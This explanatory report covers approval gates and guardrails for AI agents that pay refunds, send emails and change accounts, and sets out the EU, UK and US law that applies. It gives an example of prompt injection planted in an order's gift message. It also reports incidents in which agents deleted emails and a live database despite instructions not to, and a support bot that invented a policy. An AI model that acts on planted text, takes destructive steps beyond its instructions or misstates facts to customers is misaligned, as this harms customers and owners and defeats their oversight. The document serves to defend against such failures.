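# Approval gates and guardrails for AI agents that send emails, issue refunds and change accounts

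## How an AI agent sends an email, issues a refund or changes an account

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act on other systems as well as write text. Companies use agents to answer customers, look up orders, pay refunds and edit account records. Individuals use them to make bookings, buy things and write messages. An agent can move money or lock someone out of an account without human involvement, so developers can add guardrails. These are controls outside the model's judgement that limit, check, delay or reverse the agent's actions. One kind of guardrail is an approval gate, which holds an action until a reviewer accepts or rejects it.

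An agent differs from a plain chatbot in having tools. A language model can draft a letter, while an agent with an email tool can send it (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*). Lawyers have no settled definition of an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits: planning, calling outside tools, carrying out intermediate steps without a person's approval for each one, changing things in the outside world, and adjusting to the results. It treats tool calling as the critical one. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives a less detailed description, in which an agent takes in input and executes actions, for instance by issuing function calls, and has no category of its own in the EU AI Act.

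### One request, step by step

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent with three tools: `send_email`, `issue_refund` and `update_account`. A customer asks the agent to change the email address on file and then refund a $180 order.

Before any customer arrives, the shop's developers have written a short description of each tool, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes (for `issue_refund`, say, an order number and an amount). According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model receives only these descriptions and the results that come back. It never receives the code behind the tools. The exchange then runs like this:

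1. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message together with the tool descriptions.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. Here it is `update_account`, with the customer's account number and the new address.
3. The shop's software reads the request and runs the matching piece of ordinary code, which writes the new address into the customer's record.
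4. The software sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added, whether that is a confirmation or an error message.
5. The model reads the result and either proposes another tool call, which takes the software back to step 3, or writes a final answer.

In the shop's case, the second pass produces `issue_refund` with the order number and $180. A third might produce `send_email` with a confirmation. Then the model writes the customer a closing line and the loop ends. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same sequence and includes refunds for a lost order among its examples of what a tool might do. The two companies use different names and formats, but in both designs the developer's software carries out the calls that the model generates.

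All three of the shop's tools perform consequential actions, meaning tool calls that change someone's money, access, rights or information, or that reach a person outside the conversation. The order of the customer's two requests also matters, because once the address has changed, any receipt for the refund goes to the new one. If someone other than the account holder is typing, the account holder may never hear about the refund.

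### The gap before execution

At the end of step 2, the database still holds the old address and the shop still has the $180. Anthropic states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A developer can therefore put a check between step 2 and step 3, and the check will work even when the model reaches a wrong conclusion, because the refund code runs only when the shop's software runs it.

A check at this point receives the exact action, including the amount and the recipient, but little else. A tool call to refund $180 looks the same whether an honest customer or a thief asked for it, so a useful check usually needs other facts, such as whether the order exists, whether the parcel arrived, and how recently the address on the account changed.

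Developers don't have to put a check between the model's tool call and its execution. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made loop that runs each tool automatically when the model calls it. A developer who wants to require a person's approval, or set any other condition on execution, has to write the loop by hand. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the developer marks an individual tool (the example cancels a customer's order) as needing approval, and the run then pauses before the tool executes. With either company's software, the quickest way to build a working agent is probably to leave out the approval gate.

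With some tools, the developer has no chance to step in before a call runs. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, sometimes several times in a row, and the developer usually finds out about the calls only after they have finished. The shop can step in before its three tools run, because they act on the shop's systems and its own code has to run them.

A single model response can also contain several tool calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. The shop's agent might propose the address change and the refund together. If the software checked only the address change, it would issue the refund without checking it. The same guide recommends against asking the model for information the software already has. If the customer opened the chat from the page of the $180 order, the code can supply the order number itself, so the model cannot specify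 a different order.

### Kinds of guardrail

Access limits withhold a tool from the agent or restrict what the tool can reach. For example, an agent without `issue_refund` cannot issue refunds. A policy check, which runs outside the agent's own reasoning, tests a tool call against a rule before the call runs, then allows it, refuses it or sends it for approval. An approval gate holds the call until a human reviewer or a model reviewer (a second AI model) decides whether to allow it. Reversal undoes an action afterwards, as when the shop restores the old email address. Records list what the agent did and who or what allowed it, so that people can find and trace mistakes later.

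Usage of the word "guardrail" varies. OpenAI uses it only for automatic checks and treats human review separately. But its advice for agents that do authorised cybersecurity work combines nearly all the measures covered by the wider sense of the word: independent limits on files, networks and identities, a separate component that compares each proposed action with the agreed scope, a pause for human approval when an action is ambiguous or high-risk, and a record of decisions and outcomes. The advice doesn't include reversing actions, perhaps because little of that work can be reversed.

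Where a developer puts a check matters too. In OpenAI's software, checks on incoming requests run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on final answers run only for the last, so a refund proposed by an agent in the middle could bypass both. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that carries out the action.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Step 4 of the loop gives outsiders a way to influence the agent, because results return to the model as text in the same conversation as the customer's request. Suppose a stranger has used the gift message in a shop's order record to tell the support agent to refund the order and email the customer's details to a certain address. The model may treat that text as an instruction and act on it. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email, page or record so that an agent that reads it will act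 on their behalf.

According to Stein, the attack requires an agent to come across the planted text and have a tool that can carry out the instruction. The agent is more likely to encounter such text when it browses the open web or uses other general-purpose tools. A support agent comes close to meeting both requirements by design, since strangers write to it all day and it can pay out money. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

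A customer who lies about a missing parcel is committing ordinary fraud, not prompt injection, and could fool a human clerk too. Plenty of harm involves no bad actor. Stein also points to agents in live use that deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake. A check on the tool call can help in all of these cases because it can stop an action regardless of why the model proposed it.

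### Whose agent it is

A typical customer-service agent, as Nannini and colleagues describe it, takes a query, searches a knowledge base, retrieves the order history, replies, processes refunds or modifies orders, and escalates some cases. It becomes high-risk under the EU AI Act only if the company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. The company loses money when the agent refunds an order it should not have. But when the agent hands an account to the wrong person or refuses a refund the company owes, the customer bears the loss, despite not having chosen the agent and having no control over its settings. According to the law firm Ashurst, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has indicated that a business is accountable if its agent does something illegal and the business does not fix the problem quickly.

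Other agents deal with third parties on an individual's behalf. The regulator's example, also in Ashurst's summary, is a personal shopping and finance agent that monitors prices, negotiates offers and switches providers. If this agent makes a mistake, the user pays for the wrong flight or a worse contract. But personal agents also write to people who never agreed to deal with one. A landlord may re-let a flat after receiving a notice that the tenant never meant to send. Unlike the user, the landlord cannot switch the agent off or tell it to ask first.

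A customer's personal agent may write to the shop's support agent about the $180 order, and then no person reads the request at either end unless someone has built in a step that requires it. IT-Online's *Customers prefer third-party GenAI that chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,566 business and private customers, carried out by the research firm Gartner in February and March 2026. Customers were about three times more likely to use an outside generative AI tool than the company's own chatbot when resolving a service issue. Of those who use generative AI, 58% said they had used it to complete a task on their behalf, which could mean anything from an agent cancelling a subscription to a chatbot drafting a complaint for the customer to send.

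### How common such agents are

AI agents are spreading mostly in large companies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports from the same survey that the share was much lower, at 9%, in service operations, which include customer support.

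Even 9% is probably high for businesses in general. McKinsey advises companies on AI, and nearly nine in ten of its respondents said their organisation uses AI regularly. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys a broader range of firms and found that, in June 2026, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used any AI technology and 18% used large language models. It does not count agents separately. Part of the gap comes from survey method, since surveys that ask executives about a whole firm tend to find more AI use than surveys that ask about specific uses.

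Many deployed agents also work alongside a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers 69 deployed agents, and employees made up 52% of their users and outside customers 40%. Even the customer-facing systems typically supported a human expert, who made the final check on the agent's output. The invented shop lets its agent pay a refund without anyone checking it, which is more autonomy than most agents in that sample had.

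Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act on the outside world, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Stein could not observe whether agents used the tools after they were downloaded. Among the action tools that he rates as high-stakes and that have users worldwide, the most popular package manages permissions in Google's office software and sends emails. Refunds and customer support make up only a small share of downloads. Software development and other IT work account for 90%, which partly explains why so much of the evidence on guardrails comes from coding agents and so little from customer service.

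## What the law requires when an agent is not classed as high-risk

The shop's agent can refund $180 without a person reviewing the request, which is generally lawful in the EU. The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, meaning those in the categories to which the Act applies its full set of duties. An agent that pays refunds for a retailer normally falls outside those categories. Data protection, consumer and contract law still apply to it and often determine who pays for a mistake, but they contain far fewer rules about what a company must check before the agent acts.

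### How the AI Act classifies an agent

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The second is Annex III, a list of uses in eight broad areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex III matters more for agents that do office and service work. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the uses that Annex III names within each area count, and changing the list takes secondary legislation.

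Whether a system is on the Act's high-risk list depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider defines. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system in their work. A shop that builds and uses its own support agent is both.

Annex III covers evaluating a person's creditworthiness, as well as assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It doesn't mention refunds, returns or changes of address. If the shop started to offer payment by instalments and gave the same agent a tool for deciding who qualifies, the agent would probably become high-risk, even though its model and nearly all of its code would be the same.

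Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine common categories and note what would make each of them high-risk:

| Agent | Typical actions | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, pays refunds, modifies orders | Only as part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | Yes |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | No trigger listed |
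| Finance | Processes invoices, triggers payments | If it assesses creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Qualifies leads, drafts outreach | No trigger listed |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Only if it feeds high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Restarts and patches services | If it runs critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | Yes |
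| Personal assistant | Manages email, books travel | No trigger listed |

This classification is awkward for companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms, because they can't predict what their customers will build. Nannini and colleagues suggest that such a company either exclude uses like employment and credit, through both contracts and technical restrictions, or design for the most demanding class it can foresee. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft, a limit in the terms of use does not protect a provider whose marketing promotes high-risk uses. A customer can also take on a provider's duties, even if it did none of the original development. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a company that creates an agent to sift CVs.

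Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. According to the Commission's draft, a person's involvement cannot change the system's intended purpose, so a bank whose clerk confirms every credit refusal still runs a high-risk system. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Human involvement can help a provider show that the task is preparatory. But the exemption never covers profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics), and a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

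The draft treats agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, even if some would have been exempt on their own. An example is a bank where one agent collects an applicant's payment history, another turns it into a recommendation and a third sends the refusal. A component is exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision.

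The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and closed its consultation in July. Legal 500 reports that it had not adopted a final version by 20 November. The final text could change how the Commission interprets the exemptions, but it is unlikely to make a retail refund agent high-risk, because that classification depends on Annex III itself.

### What Article 14 would add

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

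Neither article requires a person to approve each action. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy, and context of use", as quoted by Nannini and colleagues, who argue that the same type of decision may need different oversight on different occasions. Article 14 requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification (for example, face recognition from a street camera), where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A lender could plausibly comply with Article 14 by letting an agent decide routine applications while trained staff monitor the decisions and overturn bad ones, although data protection law might still prevent this.

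These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the rules. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

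### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

The shop already has one duty under the Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that an organisation that develops a chatbot for its own use counts as its provider. The guidelines are final but not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with more lenient treatment for smaller firms.

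An agent has to disclose more than a chatbot does. Under the guidelines, it must disclose that it is artificial and identify the person it is acting for. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, it must repeat this at key steps such as authorisation. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) calls this an accountability rule more than a transparency rule, because the other party mainly needs to know who is bound by what the agent agrees to. That seems right for a landlord who receives a notice from a tenant's AI agent, since knowing that the agent claims to speak for the tenant tells the landlord whom to ring, which is more useful than knowing that software wrote the notice.

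The duty doesn't cover every message an agent writes. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, limits it to genuine two-way exchanges between the AI itself and a person. The duty doesn't apply when a customer's agent writes to the shop's agent and no person reads the exchange. Stephenson Harwood adds that the interaction must happen in real time or nearly so. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026), which describes an earlier draft of the guidelines, reports that merely receiving an AI system's output did not count as direct interaction. The shop's chat window is therefore covered, but a single refund confirmation sent by email may well not be. It is less clear whether the duty covers an email thread in which the agent answers within seconds.

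Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) reports that when a provider cannot know in advance whether an agent will interact with people, the agent must be built to disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. This matters most for personal agents. Someone who uses an agent for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so the responsibility falls on the company that supplies it.

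Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that other software can detect it. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply. Both duties concern what people are told about the agent and don't restrict what it may do, so neither makes a wrong refund less likely.

### Decisions made without a person

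Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, comes closer to requiring checks, and it applies whatever an agent's class under the AI Act. A company may not subject someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a "similarly significant" way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Where an exception applies, a company can meet these requirements with a working appeal after the decision, so Article 22 does not create a general duty to install an approval gate.

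The meaning of "similarly significant" is uncertain. The GDPR's examples are online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the factors are how far a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against the person. The guidelines also give cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect.

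In December 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and the company argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

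That reasoning could undermine a weak approval gate. If the shop's model scores refund requests for fraud and a human reviewer rejects nearly everything above a certain score, a court could treat the score as the decision, even though a person formally rejects each request. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already found that Uber staff had little more than a symbolic role in deactivating certain drivers' accounts, so Article 22 applied. The authorities' guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the outcome and who considers all the relevant data. An AI model can't fill this role, because its review is also automated processing.

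Lawmakers are loosening these rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to clarify when companies may automate decisions, including decisions a human could have made. That proposal is separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's dates. The UK has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

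California has a similar rule with a narrower reach. Businesses covered by its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making must comply from 1 January 2027 if they already use such technology for "significant decisions", which are decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contracting opportunities, or healthcare. Consumers get notice beforehand, access to information about how the technology was used and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. One exception applies when the business lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

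California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Human review of this kind can also take a decision out of GDPR Article 22, but it cannot take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class.

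### Refund deadlines and promises made by an agent

Consumer law applies the same refund rules whether an AI agent or a clerk handles the refund. In the EU, a customer who buys online can usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The trader must repay within 14 days of learning of the withdrawal, though it may wait for the goods or for proof that the customer has posted them. UK law has similar rules, and for faulty goods it requires the trader to pay within 14 days of agreeing that the customer is entitled to a refund.

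These refund deadlines keep running while a request waits for approval. Fourteen days is ample for a queue that staff clear every afternoon, so the main risks are backlogs and requests that expire in the software without anyone telling the customer. Under the faulty-goods rule, the 14 days may start when the agent writes "you are entitled to a refund" in the chat, even if the payment still needs approval. The shop would be safer if its agent promised only a decision and left any admission of entitlement until after the review.

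Banks have much less time because EU payment law normally requires them to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. This doesn't apply if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities. A two-day backlog in the review queue, which would be a nuisance at the shop, could therefore put the bank in breach every day.

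The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued guidance on agents in March 2026 that emphasises fixing their mistakes quickly. Approving every refund beforehand is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law without first going to court, so a mistake that an agent repeats across thousands of customers could become very expensive.

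In the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable in February 2024 for what its chatbot had told a customer. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with the airline, whose chatbot had told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

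Vonk (2026), in *When your agent promises something that is not true*, takes the case to mean that whatever a company's agent says counts as the company's own statement. This is a broad reading of one small-claims decision, which does not bind other courts, but the principle is probably safe to rely on because the airline's argument would have let any company avoid its obligations by automating its help desk. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the related defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

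*Moffatt* also shows a limit of checking tool calls. The chatbot gave wrong advice but changed no record and paid out no money, so a check between the model's tool call and its execution would not have caught the error. A company that wants to avoid this kind of liability has to check the agent's replies too, or at least those that state what a customer is owed.

### Mistakes when ordering or paying through an agent

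Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute on electronic contracts that covers some errors in automated transactions. It defines an "electronic agent" as any program that acts without a person reviewing what it does, a definition that fits ordinary web shops as well as language models. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract with each other even if no person was aware of it.

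Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes. Suppose a customer orders 11 lamps from a shop's agent but meant to order one. The customer can undo the transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must also notify the shop promptly after discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return the lamps, and not have benefited from them. A contract cannot take this right away. The official comment gives a confirmation screen as an example of a safeguard, so the shop can protect itself with an approval gate that asks the customer to confirm the order.

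The section gives much less help to someone whose own agent makes the mistake, because it covers an error the individual makes in dealing with another party's electronic agent. If a user tells a personal shopping agent to buy one lamp, and the agent receives the instruction correctly but orders the 11 lamps, the user has made no error, at least on the section's wording. The general law of mistake and any contract between the parties would then decide the matter. They would also decide it for a shop whose agent refunds $1,800 instead of $180, since the shop is not an individual.

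EU law requires an approval gate for many payments. When a customer pays online, the payment provider must usually confirm their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to the exact amount and payee. A personal agent buying a flight will therefore often have to wait for its user to respond. There are exemptions, including for small amounts and trusted payees. Even when approval is required, the user may still approve payment for the wrong flight.

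### Three cases near the boundary

In the first case, the shop's agent refuses a $180 refund for a parcel that never arrived. Annex III does not cover the refusal. Scoring customers for fraud as well would probably not change this, since a refund isn't credit and the creditworthiness entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

It is less clear whether GDPR Article 22 covers the refusal of a $180 refund. Losing that amount would annoy most people without having a lasting effect, but under the authorities' guidelines, a decision with little impact on most people can be significant for someone in financial difficulty. Smaller sums have met the test in other settings. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Article 22 applied to automated deductions from the earnings of a driver for Ola, a ride-hailing company. Someone could also argue that refusing a refund required by statute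 has a legal effect, but that argument seems weaker because the customer still has a right to the money and can complain to the shop, ask their card company to reverse the charge or sue. For the typical customer, the useful protection is consumer law, which makes the refusal wrong whether or not a person approved it.

An agent that closes marketplace sellers' accounts probably falls outside Annex III, even though a closure can end someone's livelihood, because a marketplace doesn't usually employ its sellers or organise their work. But Annex III does include systems intended to make decisions on the "termination of work-related contractual relationships", under a heading that also mentions access to self-employment, and the Commission's draft counts sole traders as natural persons. A court could decide that the agent is covered, particularly if the platform sets prices and tasks closely enough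 to resemble an employer.

Article 22 would protect a seller who trades under their own name and depends on the income, but not a limited company in the same position, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The EU's rules for online platforms help both. A 2019 regulation, which the Commission has proposed repealing, generally requires a marketplace to give reasons and 30 days' notice before it terminates a seller's account, with exceptions for cases such as repeated breaches. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires qualified staff at larger platforms to supervise how complaints about many suspensions are handled, so these platforms can't rely on automation alone. Neither law requires a person to make the original decision to suspend or close the account.

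The rule for couriers and drivers is stricter. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must make any decision to suspend or terminate the account of someone who does platform work. An agent may still prepare the case. A marketplace that sells both goods and delivery work may therefore be able to let its agent close a seller's account but not a courier's.

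Cutting off a household's electricity for non-payment is a serious step, but the AI Act's high-risk list doesn't clearly cover an agent that does it. Annex III names electricity supply, but only for AI used as a safety component, which a debt-collection agent is not. It also names "essential private services" as an area, but the only private uses it lists there are credit and insurance. Because the list of uses is exhaustive, the heading alone doesn't make a private supplier's disconnection agent high-risk. A system that decided on public assistance with energy bills on behalf of a public authority could be high-risk.

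Article 22, by contrast, very probably applies, because losing power immediately affects a household's living conditions and that effect is almost certainly significant. The supplier would have to show that the automated decision was necessary for the contract, or rely on another exception, and offer a human who could reverse it. The EU's electricity rules also require suppliers to tell household customers about alternatives well before a planned disconnection, and in Great Britain suppliers may not cut off certain pensioners in winter. A policy check could test conditions like these before a disconnection call runs, but only if the supplier has accurate records of who lives at the address.

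California's new rules mostly do not cover the three cases. Their list of significant decisions does not include electricity supply or retail refunds. To be covered, a seller who lost a marketplace account would have to argue that this meant losing an independent contracting opportunity.

### Bills before the US Congress

American lawmakers have proposed more specific rules for agents, mostly in response to hacking. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent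 could hack.

Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, the date of Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The bill's prospects are uncertain, partly because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. It would also do little for the shop's customers, because it builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An agent that refuses a valid refund or emails the wrong person usually has not hacked anything.

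Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed security standards for agents, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, released in June as a discussion draft, comes closest to covering everyday transactions. It would let consumers choose their own agents to deal with large online platforms, including for shopping and adjusting account settings. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that these agents would owe their users fiduciary duties, so they would have to act in the users' interests. Users would have to authorise an agent expressly, within a limited scope, and could revoke the authorisation. This would limit what the agent may do but would not require approval of each purchase. Goodman thinks that several of the conditions the Act depends on are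 not yet in place.

### Who pays, and what anyone must check first

A company that uses an agent to deal with customers will usually be responsible for the result. Consumer law puts the duty to refund on the trader, data protection law puts its duties on whoever decides how and why to use the data, and *Moffatt* suggests that blaming the software won't work. The company may struggle to recover its losses from its AI supplier. Dickinson Wright points to a large provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can leave the company with the whole loss and doesn't reduce what it owes its own customers.

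Purely financial losses are harder to recover. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and the destruction of personal data, but not financial loss alone. A tenant whose AI agent ended their lease by mistake therefore could not use it to claim the cost of moving. They would have to rely on their contract with the agent's supplier, which may exclude such claims, or on national negligence law.

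Few laws require checks as specifically as EU payment law, which requires approval, or the coming rules that will give couriers a human decision. The GDPR's security duties are more general, but they can also require a check. In 2019 Germany's federal data protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because callers to its helpline could get extensive customer information by giving a name and date of birth. A court in Bonn cut the fine to €900,000 the following year but upheld the finding that the authentication was inadequate. An agent that changes a customer's email address after asking only for the same two facts would expose its operator to the same complaint.

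The law requires security appropriate to the risk but leaves the method to the company. The shop could ask for a one-time code, send a warning to the old address, delay the change for a day or have an employee review it. No statute ranks these options or specifies whether the agent should hold a $180 refund because the address changed five minutes earlier. If the shop is later sued or investigated, a court or regulator may decide that it should have held the refund. Part of the debate over approval gates is whether the prospect of liability is enough to make companies choose well.

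## The argument for approval before an agent acts on other people

The law mostly leaves the shop to decide whether to check a refund or a change of address before it happens. Someone who thinks the shop should check therefore needs an argument that doesn't rest on the AI Act. A fairly complete one has five premises:

1. A legal risk class describes what a system is for, not how much harm one of its actions can do.
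2. Agents take wrong actions often enough to matter, even against explicit instructions.
3. Nobody can undo some of those actions, and the harm falls on people who never chose the agent.
4. The company that runs the agent bears only part of the loss, so if it weighs only its own costs it will check too little.
5. A check before the action runs prevents harm at an acceptable cost.

The premises support a weaker rule than requiring a person to approve every action that affects someone else, mainly because the fifth premise is true of only some checks.

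### A system's purpose and an action's harm

The harm from a single tool call depends less on the system's purpose than on factors such as the amount, the recipient and whether anyone can reverse it. The AI Act treats a recruitment agent as high-risk even when it is booking a meeting room, but not a shop's agent that gives a thief access to a customer's account.

A very similar theft happened at Instagram. Its owner, Meta, ran an AI support tool for people locked out of their accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, users could ask the tool to email them a password-reset link, but the system did not properly verify that the email address belonged to the account. Strangers received working links to other people's accounts. Annex III doesn't mention account recovery, so a tool like this would very probably not count as high-risk.

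Lawmakers had good reasons to class systems by purpose in the Act, although the shop still can't tell from the risk class which of its three tools needs a check. A company needs to know its duties before it launches a product, and it couldn't if they changed with every tool call. Some harms also appear only across many decisions. A recruitment agent might reject slightly too many older applicants, even if a reviewer would not stop any single rejection.

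### Instructions that did not hold

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 emails. In a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), Yue said she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

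The likely cause is context compaction. When a long session fills the space available for text, the software compresses the earlier part so that the model can continue, and Yue's instruction to wait may have been lost when this happened. This explanation is not certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces replies in which Yue wrote that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and didn't know whether she had missed one.

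The next case involves a coding agent, so it is weaker evidence about customer service. An agent made by the software company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April 2026. Leib (2026) gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system, when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and about nine seconds later the company's customer data was gone.

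PocketOS hosted its database with a company called Railway. Abdelwahab describes the event from Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token (in effect a password for software) on the user's machine that covered everything in the account. It used the token to send Railway a deletion command, which Railway's system carried out at once. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions had prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

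When Crane confronted the agent, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be what went wrong, but a model's later explanation is more generated text, so it is poor evidence of what caused the action. It is clearer that both Yue and PocketOS had put their rule in the model's instructions, and that no software outside the model enforced it.

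A third case involves only what an AI bot wrote to customers. In April 2025, users of Cursor's coding tool found that switching devices logged them out. Those who emailed customer support got an answer from "Sam", an AI bot, which said this was expected under a new login policy, but Cursor had no such policy. One email, quoted by eWeek, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. According to Fortune, users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, acknowledged the mistake on Reddit.

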